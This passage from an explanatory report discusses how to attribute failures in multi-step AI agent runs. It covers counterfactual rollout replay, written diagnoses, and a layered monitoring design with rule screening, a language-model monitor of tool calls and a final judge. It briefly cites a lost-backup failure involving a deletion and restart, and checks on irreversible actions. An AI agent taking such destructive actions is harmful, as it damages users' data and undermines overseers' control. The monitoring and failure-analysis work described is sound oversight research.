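Step-level results can also help to train agents, because the final outcome of a 50-step run does not show which actions were good. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes a coding agent that made a typo in an error message at turn 6 and failed the final test. The training software returned to that turn, sampled a different edit and let the agent continue, and the agent passed. Most of the original run had been correct, but the original edit got a score of 0 − 1 = −1, the result of the failed run minus that of the passing one. One such comparison can mislead for the same reason as one successful rerun, so the method depends on averaging many comparisons.

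A written diagnosis can help an agent without retraining. Deng and colleagues added their diagnoses to a system that turns past runs into instructions for an agent. Accuracy on later tasks rose by 6 to 15 percentage points compared with the same system without the diagnoses.

### Combining the two levels

*SafeHarness* (2026) uses both levels. Rules screen every tool call, a language model examines the calls that the rules pass on, and a separate judge gives one verdict on the finished run. A failure analysis could add attribution to such a design:

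1. During the run, check each irreversible action against the whole record so far.
2. At the end, check the state of the world as well as the log, and apply rules about totals and sequences.
3. If the run failed, have a model list several suspect steps, with reasons.
4. Re-run from each suspect step, with the corrected action and with the original one, several times each.
5. If no single correction helps, try correcting two or more steps together.

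With three suspects and five continuations of each kind, step 4 needs 30 partial runs. That is reasonable for a serious failure but too much work to repeat for every failed run.

The analyst can then record every correction that worked, with its success rate, instead of forcing the failure into one row of a failure table. For the lost backup, the analyst would make three entries, one each for the copy, the deletion and the restart.
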